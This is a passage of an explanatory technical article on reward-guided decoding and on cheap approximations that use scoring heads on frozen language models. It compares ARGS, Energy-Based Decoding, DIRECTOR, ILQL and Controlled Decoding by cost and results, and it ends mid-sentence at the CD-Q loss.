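# Cheap approximations to reward-model-guided decoding with trained heads on frozen language models

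## How reward-guided decoding works and what it costs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reward-guided decoding, a separate model scores candidate continuations, and the decoding procedure favours those with high scores. The language model's weights stay fixed, so users can change its behaviour by swapping the scoring model instead of fine-tuning. However, decoding is slower because the scorer may have to run many times for every token. A small trained layer might reduce this delay by estimating the scores from numbers the language model already computes. Whether that can work depends on what the full method computes and which steps take the most time.

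### Logits, hidden states and heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in the prefix, which is the prompt and the answer so far, and passes it through a stack of layers. The trunk is every layer below the output layer. At each token position, the trunk computes a hidden state, a vector of d numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The value of d is 1,280 in GPT-2 Large and 8,192 in LLaMA 65B. The output layer multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix to produce one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

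Decoding turns those probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the standard options: greedy search takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens after rescaling their probabilities, and a temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the process repeats.

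A head is a small layer or shallow network that takes hidden states as input and returns scores. The output layer is a head, and an engineer can attach a second one to the same trunk without changing the first. The generator is the frozen language model that produces the text, and π(v | s) is the probability it assigns to token v after prefix s.

### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how desirable the answer is. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, describes the common build: a transformer trunk topped by a value head, a layer that returns a single number instead of one per vocabulary token. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label from a human rater (or from another model) for the better one. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons,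 which puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where x is the prompt, r the reward and σ the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin flip; a lead of one point means 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores enter it, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The raters also compare finished answers, which becomes awkward once a decoding method needs a score for half a sentence.

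### The objective and its solution

A decoder that chased reward alone would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the generator. In the form used by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, the task is to find the distribution q over complete answers y that maximises

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ π)

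Here E_q is the average over answers drawn from q. The KL divergence is the average of log( q(y | x) / π(y | x) ) over the same answers, in nats, and it is zero when q and π agree. The guidance strength β sets the exchange rate: a small β keeps q close to the generator, a large one lets the reward dominate. The solution reweights the generator's own distribution:

p(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

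with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Substituting p into the objective turns it into (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is q = p.

Notation varies between papers, which makes settings harder to compare. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the KL term by β, so its β is the inverse of the one above. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses λ for the guidance strength.

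The solution ranks complete answers, but the generator writes tokens. An exact conversion gives this rule for the next token v after prefix s:

p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · ( average of exp(β · r) over everything the generator might write after s and v )

That average runs over every possible ending. Chittepu and colleagues call the resulting next-token distribution intractable and point out that token-level methods do not match it. A practical method has to replace the average with an estimate from a value function, which predicts from a prefix the reward that the finished text will get.

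Mudgal and colleagues simplified the estimate by changing the objective. Their V(s) is the average reward when the generator finishes the text from s. At each token they weigh the expected rise in V against the KL divergence for that token alone, and the solution is π(v | s) · exp( β · V(s, v) ), rescaled to sum to 1. This has almost the same form as the exact rule but a different target. Suppose every ending after token A earns 0.5, while endings after token B earn 1 or 0 with equal chance. V is 0.5 for both, so the token-level rule doesn't change their relative odds. At β = 2 the exact rule multiplies A by e, about 2.72, and B by the average of e² and 1, about 4.19. It favours B because later steps can still steer towards the endings that earn 1. So even a perfect estimate of V doesn't give the sequence-level optimum, and neither does a head trained to approximate it.

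### One step in numbers

For example, the generator might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scorer might give them scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 2, the multipliers exp(β × score) are 1.49, 6.05 and 1.22. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives weights of 0.746, 1.815 and 0.244. Dividing these by their sum, 2.805, gives new probabilities of about 0.27, 0.65 and 0.09. The second token is now the most likely, and the expected score has risen from 0.39 to 0.64. The KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is about 0.26 nats.

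Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, write the same step as softmax(z + βρ), where z holds the logits of the top k tokens and ρ their rewards. Adding β times the reward to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(β × reward) before normalization. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, but changing their scale does, so values of β do not carry over between papers. Deng and Raffel used rewards between 0 and 1 and tried β from 10 to 500.

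### Whole answers, blocks or tokens

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The generator writes N complete answers, the reward model scores each one, and the procedure returns the answer with the highest score. It needs no value function, because the reward model only scores finished text. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N nats on the KL divergence of the output distribution from π. The bound is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64, so generating four times as many answers raises it by a factor of only about 1.7. The user also has to wait until all N answers are complete.

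Block-by-block search applies the same idea to stretches of text. The generator writes K continuations of M tokens each, a scorer picks the best, and the next round starts from there. The user can read each block as soon as it is chosen. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward from choosing among whole answers with up to ten times fewer samples per round. Because the scorer has to score unfinished answers, the method again needs a value function.

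Token-level guidance goes all the way down and adjusts the probabilities at every step. The plainest example is from 2024: Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used an ordinary reward model with no value function at all. Their procedure for one token runs as follows:

1. The generator computes its output for the prefix and keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. The procedure appends each of them to the prefix, and the reward model scores all k extended prefixes.
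3. It adds the reward, times a weight w, to the generator's output for that token. This w is the guidance strength β under another letter.
4. It takes the token with the highest total, or samples among the k.

The frozen generator was LLaMA-7B, first fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained part was a reward model of the same size, which picked the preferred answer in 74.58 per cent of held-out pairs. With k = 10, w = 1.5 and answers of up to 128 tokens, the average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding. That figure is somewhat circular, since the reward model that steered the text also graded it. With GPT-4 as judge on 300 prompts, the guided answers won or tied in 64.33 per cent of cases. Going from 10 candidates to 40 made little difference. Raising w increased the average reward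 up to a point, then reduced it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer.

ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) questions whether this gives a sound rule for choosing tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as its token-level baseline, with k = 25. However, newer results do not clearly favour token-level guidance. When Chittepu and colleagues compared token-level and response-level methods on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-N did best among the methods that leave the generator frozen, and came close to fine-tuning. The low-compute approximation that copies token-by-token search most faithfully may therefore not be the most useful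 one.

### Full-cost guidance in 2026

Researchers are still developing the compute-intensive version of reward-guided decoding. In *The Missing Piece*, Wang and colleagues propose Energy-Based Decoding, which requires no training. It takes a frozen generator and an existing reward model and tries to sample from the reweighted distribution p over complete answers.

The generator writes four answers, and the reward model scores them. Their mean and standard deviation put all later scores for the prompt on a common scale, and the best of the four becomes the current answer. Twelve rounds of revision follow. In each round, the current answer is cut at a random block boundary, the generator rewrites everything after the cut, and the reward model scores the result. The new answer always replaces the current one if it scores better. If it scores worse, it is accepted with probability exp(β × difference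 in score), which at the default β of 3.5 is about 3 per cent for a drop of one standard deviation.

This is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant cannot be computed. Because each new ending is drawn from π, the generator's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, leaving only the rewards. With infinitely many rounds, the answers would follow p exactly. Twelve rounds do not guarantee this, and Wang and colleagues present the method as a fixed-budget procedure.

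The revision scheme raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no instruction training, from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.558 to 0.720 on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. But the scheme was compared only with direct decoding and Power Sampling, a search method that uses no reward model. Because it samples four full answers and twelve rewritten endings, the most useful missing control is best-of-N with the same amount of generated text. Without that control, it is unclear how much revision improves on simply selecting answers by reward.

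Averaged over the mathematics, science and coding tests, the method took 8 to 22 times as long as direct decoding, depending on the model. On open-ended writing it took 20 to 35 times as long. The size of the reward model hardly affected the time. For Qwen3-8B-Base on Math500, each question took 106.8 seconds with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 108.1 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter one. The reward model runs only sixteen times per answer here, so generating text must take up almost all of the time. Even a scoring head that ran instantly would save almost no time, and the same is broadly true of best-of-N with long answers.

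### Counting the cost token by token

Token-level guidance can require a lot of computation for scoring, and the amount depends on the type of scorer. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) distinguishes two types, using the labels V and Q from reinforcement learning. A V-style scorer takes the prefix plus one candidate token, so each candidate needs its own evaluation. A Q-style scorer takes only the prefix, and its output layer scores all candidate next tokens at once.

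With 20 candidates per step and a 128-token answer, a V-style scorer makes 20 × 128 = 2,560 evaluations, while a Q-style scorer makes 128 passes. A Q-style head on the generator's own hidden states needs no extra trunk passes, because the generator already computes those states to produce the answer.

The figure of 2,560 assumes that the scorer processes only the new token for each candidate. If it reread the whole answer each time, it would process about 165,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. Deng and Raffel avoided this with a reward model that reads strictly from left to right. Its internal results for earlier tokens never change, so it can store and reuse them. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of its square. However, the stored results take up memory, which they report lowers throughput.

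The computation needed for each evaluation depends on the size of the scorer. Their reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, that predicted human ratings of toxicity or sentiment. By their estimate, scoring 20 candidates per step raised the total computation to 3.4 times that of GPT-2 Large alone, but only to 1.03 times that of LLaMA 65B alone. With LLaMA 65B, even a perfect head that required no computation could therefore save at most 3 per cent of the total. Reward models for general preferences tend to be much bigger. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the scorer and generator are the same size, V-style scoring of 20 candidates takes roughly 21 times the computation of unguided generation.

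Elapsed time grows more slowly than that because a graphics processor can score the candidates in parallel. Khanov and colleagues found that generation took 1.9 times as long as normal with ten candidates and the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model. The reward models in that set of experiments had 125 or 350 million parameters.

A linear head that maps a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to scores for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent of the roughly 6.4 billion in the trunk of LLaMA 7B. If the decoder needs scores for only 20 candidates, it can use just the 20 corresponding rows of the head's weight matrix.

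At token level, only a Q-style head on the generator needs little extra computation. A V-style head would need the hidden state that follows each candidate, so the generator's trunk would have to process all 20 candidates. This restriction doesn't apply to blocks or finished answers, because the generator has already computed the hidden states of everything it wrote.

### Three designs that go by similar names

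Every reward model has some kind of head, so a phrase like "a lightweight reward head" can refer to quite different architectures. The important difference is which model's trunk produces the hidden states.

A head on the frozen generator has no trunk of its own. The generator's weights stay fixed, and training touches only the added layer.

A small separate model has its own trunk, and training usually changes most of it. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) and its Q-style successor, RAD-Q, both use such a model. For RAD, Deng and Raffel replaced the output layer of GPT-2 Small with one that returns a single number, then fine-tuned the model. Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q to imitate RAD. Its output layer resembles a head trained on a frozen language model, but it sits on a second language model in which they fine-tuned everything except the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors.

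The remaining design keeps a full-size reward model and changes only how it produces scores. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) presents a reward model that scores the entire vocabulary in one call. This removes the factor of 20 but still requires a pass through a second large trunk for every token.

| Design | What training changes | Extra work for 128 tokens, 20 candidates |
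|---|---|---|
| Q-style head on the frozen generator | The head only | No trunk pass |
| Small separate model, Q-style (RAD-Q) | The small model, except its embeddings | 128 passes through a small trunk |
| Small separate model, V-style (RAD) | The small model | 2,560 evaluations by a small trunk |
| Full-size reward model that scores all tokens at once | The reward model | 128 passes through a large trunk |
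| Full-size reward model, V-style (ARGS) | The reward model | 2,560 evaluations by a large trunk |

The designs also need different access to the generator. Troshin and colleagues assume access only to the logits of the top k tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide. A head needs the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights. A separate model can also be reused with other generators. Deng and Raffel used the same GPT-2 Small scorer on LLaMA models of four sizes, though the results were weaker than on GPT-2 Large, which they attribute to differences in tokenization between the two families. A head trained on one generator's hidden states can't be reused this way, because another model's states have different meanings and often a different length. The head is also limited to the information in its generator's hidden states, whereas a separate model can learn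 features of the text that the generator didn't need for predicting the next token.

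## Scoring heads beside the output layer (DIRECTOR and ILQL)

Of the designs compared above, a Q-style head on the generator's own hidden states needs the least extra computation, and two groups published something close to it in 2022. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) puts a classifier next to the output layer of a language model. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (ILQL; Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) learns its scores by reinforcement learning. Both score the whole vocabulary in one pass. The main version of DIRECTOR trains the trunk along with its heads, and that of ILQL keeps its heads on a second transformer, so neither is a head on a frozen generator. The closest match is a side experiment in *DIRECTOR* with the trunk frozen.

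*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) had already scored the whole vocabulary at once by using a separate small language model alongside the main one. It ran the small model twice per token, once conditioned on a wanted attribute and once on an unwanted one, and used Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of probabilities into a score for every possible next token.

### DIRECTOR's second output layer

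Suppose we want text with some property, such as being free of insults. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token v given that property is proportional to the generator's probability π(v | s) times the probability that the text has the property once v is added. Estimating the second factor requires a classifier that can judge unfinished text. FUDGE (2021) runs a separate classifier on each candidate token. DIRECTOR instead computes this factor from the language model's own trunk.

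The trunk computes a hidden state h(s) for the prefix and passes it to two linear layers of the same size. One is the usual output layer. The other also returns one number per vocabulary token, but each number goes through its own logistic function:

c(v | s) = σ( w_v · h(s) )

Here w_v is the row of weights belonging to token v, and c(v | s) estimates the probability that the text is acceptable after v. The row stands in for the candidate, so the only extra work per token is one matrix multiplication, as large as the one in the output layer. (A linear head also limits the rank of the table of scores it can produce to about d.)

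At decoding, the two outputs combine as

p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · c(v | s)^γ

This is the same as adding γ · log c(v | s) to the token's logit, so γ acts as the guidance strength β and the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Arora and colleagues used γ = 5 for safety. At that value, a token with c = 0.9 keeps 59 per cent of its weight before rescaling, and a token with c = 0.5 keeps 3 per cent.

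Training uses ordinary text for the output layer and labelled text for the classifier. The joint loss is

L = L_LM + γ · L_class

where L_LM is the usual next-token loss and L_class is the classifier's cross-entropy. Training alternates between batches of the two kinds, and both losses change the trunk. The training and decoding values of γ are separate settings: the best safety model used 0.2 in training and 5 at decoding. Many labels cover a whole sequence, so Arora and colleagues copied the sequence's label to each of its tokens.

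Each labelled position contains only one actual token, so only one of the classifier's tens of thousands of outputs gets a label there. The other outputs depend on the shared trunk and on their own weight rows, which that label doesn't train, yet decoding uses all of them. Arora and colleagues tried an extra penalty that pulls the unlabelled outputs towards a neutral value of 0.5, and it helped on two of their three tasks.

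### DIRECTOR against rerankers and guided baselines

The safety and contradiction tests started from BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. The safety prompts were toxic comments from Wikipedia, to which the plain model tended to give toxic replies. The contradiction prompts came from DECODE, a dataset of dialogues with human labels for contradictions. Trained classifiers graded the responses.

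All the baselines added a transformer with 300 million parameters. The reranker chose among finished candidates from beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel. FUDGE rescored the ten most probable tokens at every step. PACER, a variant of FUDGE, guided the choice of tokens and then reranked the finished candidates.

| Method | Safe responses | Seconds per example | Responses without contradiction | Seconds per example |
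|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| DIRECTOR, trunk trained | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| DIRECTOR, trunk trained, with the 0.5 penalty | 93.3% | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.24 |
| DIRECTOR, trunk frozen | 77.5% | 0.52 | 91.4% | 0.24 |

Quality on ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap with human replies, barely changed, from 0.159 for the unguided model on the safety task to 0.156 for DIRECTOR. Human raters judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR responses safe, compared with 54 for the unguided model. They preferred DIRECTOR's response 67 times and the unguided model's 17 times, with 66 ties. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, with safe responses rising from 56.1 to 86.2 per cent.

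According to the appendix of *DIRECTOR*, the reranker used the same classifier that graded the responses for safety. It was therefore optimising the test score directly, yet it reached only 74.6 per cent, presumably because the beam often contained no safe response. Token-level guidance can avoid this problem by changing which responses the model generates.

The third test, on repetition, is less favorable to DIRECTOR. Arora and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 Medium, labelled the repeated phrases automatically and trained the classifier on those labels. DIRECTOR lowered the repetition score from 74.75 to 20.50, but a hand-written rule that forbids repeating any three-token sequence during beam search reached 20.99 with no training. Part of DIRECTOR's gain came from shorter outputs, and a variant constrained to produce outputs about as long as the baseline's scored 35.95.

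In some experiments, joint training also made the output layer slightly worse at predicting text, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the two tasks sharing weights. DIRECTOR therefore changes the generator even when γ is zero at decoding.

### The same head on a frozen trunk

In the frozen version, Arora and colleagues first trained the language model, then froze the trunk and output layer and trained only the classifier head. Setting γ = 0 gives exactly the original generator.

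DIRECTOR reports that training only a classifier head on a frozen trunk "does not work well", because the classifier is weaker when the trunk can't adapt to it. That is fair for safety, where this method achieved 57 per cent of the improvement from joint training, but less so for repetition, where it achieved roughly three-quarters, and contradiction, where it achieved 95 per cent.

But the verdict looks too harsh if the question is whether a head that adds little compute can replace a separate scorer. On safety, the frozen head beat the reranker, FUDGE and PACER, each of which needed a second transformer. On contradiction, it beat the reranker and FUDGE and came within 0.1 points of PACER, in about a thirtieth of the time. The models are small and the results are single test-set figures without error ranges, so the ranking among close results is uncertain. The times are also rough. The frozen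 version took 0.52 seconds on safety and the jointly trained one 0.32, although both do the same computation for each token. Differences in response length or machine load could account for that.

Arora and colleagues mention that in preliminary experiments, a classifier head was more accurate when it was deeper or had its own copies of the last few trunk layers, but it also used more memory and ran more slowly. They published no figures for these experiments.

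In every DIRECTOR variant, the classifier learns from human or automatic labels rather than by imitating a reward model. The experiments therefore show how well the head steers the text, but not how closely it could match a given scorer.

### How ILQL learns its scores

A DIRECTOR label describes how a recorded text turned out, so the classifier learns roughly how often texts with a given prefix are acceptable. Texts that went wrong later through an avoidable choice lower that estimate. ILQL tries to estimate a prefix's value if good choices follow. Its function Q(s, v) is the expected future reward after writing token v at prefix s, and V(s) is the value of the prefix itself.

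The method belongs to offline reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards attached and generates nothing new during training. Snell and colleagues used three transformers, all of them GPT-2 Small:

- The generator. They fine-tuned it on the recorded text by ordinary next-token training, and it stays fixed at decoding.
- The value transformer, with two Q heads and one V head. Training changes the heads and the trunk below them.
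- A slowly updated copy of the value transformer, which supplies stable targets during training.

Each head has two layers. GPT-2 Small has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one Q head has about 78 million weights, well over half as many as GPT-2 Small itself. Decoding runs two transformers, the generator and the value model.

The loss has two main parts. With s′ for the next prefix, r for the reward at this step and δ for a discount factor of 0.99, they are

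( r + δ · V(s′) − Q(s, v) )²

| τ − 1[ Q(s, v) < V(s) ] | · ( Q(s, v) − V(s) )²

The first part trains Q to equal the immediate reward plus the value of the state that v leads to. The reward arrives only at the end of a speaker's turn, so repeated training is needed to carry its effect back to earlier tokens. In the second part, the bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so squared errors get the weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, V settles on the average of the Q values in the data. A larger τ pulls V towards the highest of them. For example, if two next tokens are equally common and have Q values of 0 and 1, V settles at τ.

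In the example from the previous section, tokens A and B both have an average reward of 0.5, but B's endings earn either 1 or 0. If a single later token decides which ending follows B, ILQL with τ = 0.9 assigns B a value of about 0.9 and A a value of about 0.5. The exact rule for β = 2 corresponds to a value of 0.72 for B. ILQL thus favors B over A, as the exact rule does, but its loss doesn't tie τ to β, and no fixed τ would reproduce the exact rule at every prefix.

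The third part of the loss is the conservatism term:

− α · log( exp Q(s, v) / Σ_u exp Q(s, u) )

This term treats the Q values as logits and trains them to predict the recorded token v, which pushes down the Q values of all the other tokens. Snell and colleagues added it because the generator gives a small probability to tokens that never occur after a given prefix in the data. Without the term, Q gets no training on those tokens, and an accidentally high value would make the decoder pick one. DIRECTOR handles the same problem by training unlabelled outputs toward 0.5. ILQL's term has the side effect of making the learned Q mix an estimate of reward with a measure of how likely each token is, because the term by itself would be smallest if Q were the logits of a language model trained on the data.

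### Why V drops out at decoding

ILQL chooses the next token from

p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · exp( β · (Q(s, v) − V(s)) )

V(s) is the same for every candidate, so it only shifts all the scores by the same amount. The factor exp(−β · V(s)) cancels when the decoder rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which leaves

p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · exp( β · Q(s, v) )

The V head is needed to train Q, but a decoder that guides token by token can discard it after training. The difference Q − V is also useful for inspection. Snell and colleagues printed this difference for each word of some toxic comments, and many of the words had negative values.

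### What ILQL achieved

The experiments cover three tasks. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the model loses a point for each wrong guess, and the data came from 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. In Visual Dialogue, the model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point for every turn until its partner's answers identify the image well enough. Two harder versions also subtract 2 points whenever a question gets a yes-or-no answer, and they differ in how strictly they define such answers. In the Reddit task, the model writes replies, which either get 0, −5 or −10 points from a toxicity filter or earn 10 points if they seem likely to attract upvotes.

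| Method | Wordle | Visual Dialogue | With yes/no penalty | With stricter penalty | Reddit toxicity | Reddit upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 | 0.0 | 9.83 |
| Single-step version (τ = 0.5) | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 | 0.0 | 6.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the best examples | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 | −0.74 | 7.06 |
| Fine-tuning on everything | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 | −3.51 | 4.87 |

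ILQL's advantage is greatest where the recorded text is far from optimal under the reward. It has no advantage on the standard Visual Dialogue reward, for which the human data are already close to ideal. The single-step version, which only estimates average outcomes, achieves most of the improvement on the yes/no rewards and all of it on toxicity. Averages are much simpler to learn, so this result matters for anyone who wants a head that needs little compute.

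The best ILQL figures for the first two Visual Dialogue rewards come from setting β = ∞, where the decoder ignores the generator and takes the token with the highest Q. With the yes/no penalty, this scored −5.57, against −5.69 for the same value model at β = 16. Text written by Q alone can be fluent because the conservatism term trains Q to favor likely tokens. Changing the generator's probabilities at decoding still beat fine-tuning it on the learned values, which Snell and colleagues found scored −5.96 with one training method and −7.58 with another.

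High guidance strengths also damage the text. On the upvote task, word overlap with the real replies was 5 at β = 1 and 0.15 at β = 32, compared with 7 for the fine-tuned model. On the toxicity task, human raters judged sets of replies written at β = 4 more diverse than sets written at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. The moderate setting of β = 4 was enough to make toxic replies rare. Raters called 4 of 164 replies toxic at that setting, compared with 43 of 159 for the fine-tuned model, and word overlap was as good as without guidance.

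Snell and colleagues compared ILQL's speed with that of utterance-level methods, which generate several complete utterances and rank them. ILQL took 5.1 seconds per dialogue, while its own utterance-level version took 22.1 seconds. CHAI, an earlier utterance-level method, took 12.1 seconds and matched ILQL's best score, but was more sensitive to its settings.

ILQL approximates a reward model only on some tasks. Game results and real upvotes are outcomes recorded in the data, but the toxicity rewards came from OpenAI's filter, and in one upvote experiment the training rewards came from a classifier built on RoBERTa. In those cases the Q heads learned to predict a separate scorer's output from unfinished text, as they would need to do in a low-compute version of reward-guided decoding. Snell and colleagues never ran a search with the filter or the classifier itself, so ILQL's results can't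 be compared with those of the full method.

### A less favourable test in dialogue

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) at ASAPP, a customer service software company, tested ILQL on a simpler problem in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*. They wanted a model to suggest replies close in meaning to what a human agent had written. The reward was 1 if an automatic similarity measure reached 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The main comparison used DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, as the base model.

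The experiments compare ILQL with two methods that need no value function. One fine-tunes the model only on high-reward replies. The other, the Decision Transformer, adds each reply's reward to the input during training and sets that input to the highest reward at test time. In this version of ILQL, the Q and V heads sit on the language model itself, which brings it closer to DIRECTOR's layout. However, the base model was fine-tuned for every method rather than kept frozen.

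They also replaced the conservatism term. The original compares Q with the single recorded token at each position. The new term penalises the KL divergence between the base model's next-token distribution and the guided one. It covers the whole vocabulary, which they argue suits cases with few human examples. As written, the new penalty is zero when Q gives every token the same score, so it pulls Q towards uniform scores, much as DIRECTOR's penalty does. The original term instead pulls Q towards the token frequencies in the data. A moderate weight on the new penalty improved results, but above 0.05 it dominated the loss and results got worse.

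Sodhi and colleagues found that ILQL worked better as a ranker than as a generator, and reported only its ranking results. The base model wrote several replies and each method picked one. On ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations, ILQL's choices earned the reward in 28.5 per cent of cases, compared with 26.6 for fine-tuning on good replies, 25.7 for the Decision Transformer and 25.1 for the base model's own probabilities. On TaskMaster-3, which covers cinema bookings, the Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than ILQL, at 44.2 per cent to 43.9.

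Generating replies directly worked better than ranking them. The Decision Transformer earned the reward in 32.1 per cent of ABCD cases when it generated the reply itself, and on TaskMaster-3 even the unmodified base model earned it in 44.6 per cent. The ranking and generation tests may differ in their settings, but there is no sign here that ILQL's extra components are worth adding.

Sodhi and colleagues offer a reason. Methods like ILQL can join the good first half of one recorded episode to the good second half of another if both pass through the same state. In text, the state is the entire prefix, so two texts share states only until they first differ, which leaves these methods little to join. Snell and colleagues built an artificial Wordle dataset that required such joining, and ILQL handled it better than the single-step version. On games taken from Twitter, the difference was a tenth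 of a guess.

### What later designs kept

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) applies ILQL's Q and V heads and its loss to multi-turn conversations. Each head is a single linear layer on the language model's final hidden state, whereas the original ILQL used two-layer networks on a separate transformer. The paper also tries a simpler loss that drops the V head and fits Q directly to the total reward that followed in the data. It trains the language model together with the heads, so it doesn't test them on a frozen generator either.

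Their stated decoding rule leaves out the generator's probabilities, π, and makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(β · Q) under the simple loss, or exp(β · (Q − V)) under ILQL's. For any given Q the two give the same distribution, because V cancels as before. Omitting π matters more, because Q then has to represent everything the generator has learned about grammar and plausible wording as well as the reward. A small head trained only to predict reward could not do that.

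RAD-Q kept the single pass but replaced both the labels of DIRECTOR and the step-by-step value learning of ILQL with direct imitation of RAD.

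## A small model that scores unfinished text (Controlled Decoding)

DIRECTOR learned from labels and ILQL mostly from recorded outcomes, so neither shows how well a trained component can approximate a particular reward model. Mudgal and colleagues at Google studied this in Controlled Decoding, released in 2023 and presented at ICML in 2024. They kept the generator frozen and trained a separate model, the prefix scorer, to read an unfinished answer and predict the score a reward model will give the finished one. Much of the method comes from FUDGE, the slow baseline in the DIRECTOR experiments.

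### FUDGE and the label of the finished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers a frozen generator toward text with a chosen property, such as a formal tone. It uses a classifier to reweight the generator's next-token probabilities by Bayes' rule, as DIRECTOR later did. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and gave each prefix the label of the full text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished text will have the property, not whether the prefix already has it.

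One task was to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables in the right metre. In one example, the line had seven syllables so far and had to rhyme with "fear". Adding "clear" next would have made the rhyme but left the line too short. The guided generator wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

The trained parts were LSTMs, small recurrent networks that read the text itself. Most of their training data for this task came from ten million passages written by the generator, GPT-2 Medium. At each step, the LSTMs scored the generator's 200 most probable tokens. FUDGE met all the couplet rules for 44 per cent of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned generator and none for the unguided one. FUDGE needs only the generator's logits, so the user can swap in any other generator with the same tokenization.

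Another baseline, PPLM, is closer to a small trained head. It puts shallow predictors on the generator's top hidden layer and uses their gradients to change the hidden states during decoding. It completed no couplets correctly. Yang and Klein found that its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, and they suspect that the last hidden layer doesn't hold this information in an easily extractable form. Other heads could have the same problem, though perhaps only with properties like the sound of a word, which matters little for predicting ordinary prose. PPLM did better at keeping to a topic. Human raters judged 45 per cent of its passages on topic, compared with 74 per cent for FUDGE.

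### Two ways to train the scorer

Controlled Decoding replaces the yes-or-no label with a reward. It trains a small model to predict V(s), the average reward over the endings the generator itself would write. Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train it.

They call the simpler one CD-FUDGE:

1. The generator writes a complete answer y to a training prompt x.
2. The reward model scores the answer once, which gives r(x, y).
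3. Every prefix s_t of the answer receives this score as its target.
4. Training adjusts the scorer's weights θ to reduce the squared error.

The loss for one answer is

L_F = ½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − r(x, y) )²

The reward of a single answer is a poor estimate of the average reward. If a prefix has endings that earn 0 or 1 with equal chance, each target is 0 or 1, though the average is 0.5. But the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the targets, so with enough samples the scorer moves towards 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of L_F equals, on average, the gradient from training against the true V. This holds only if the generator wrote the answers. If they came from another writer, the scorer would learn the average reward of that writer's endings.

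CD-Q instead fits each prefix to the expected score one token later. It relies on the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value after the next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The loss is

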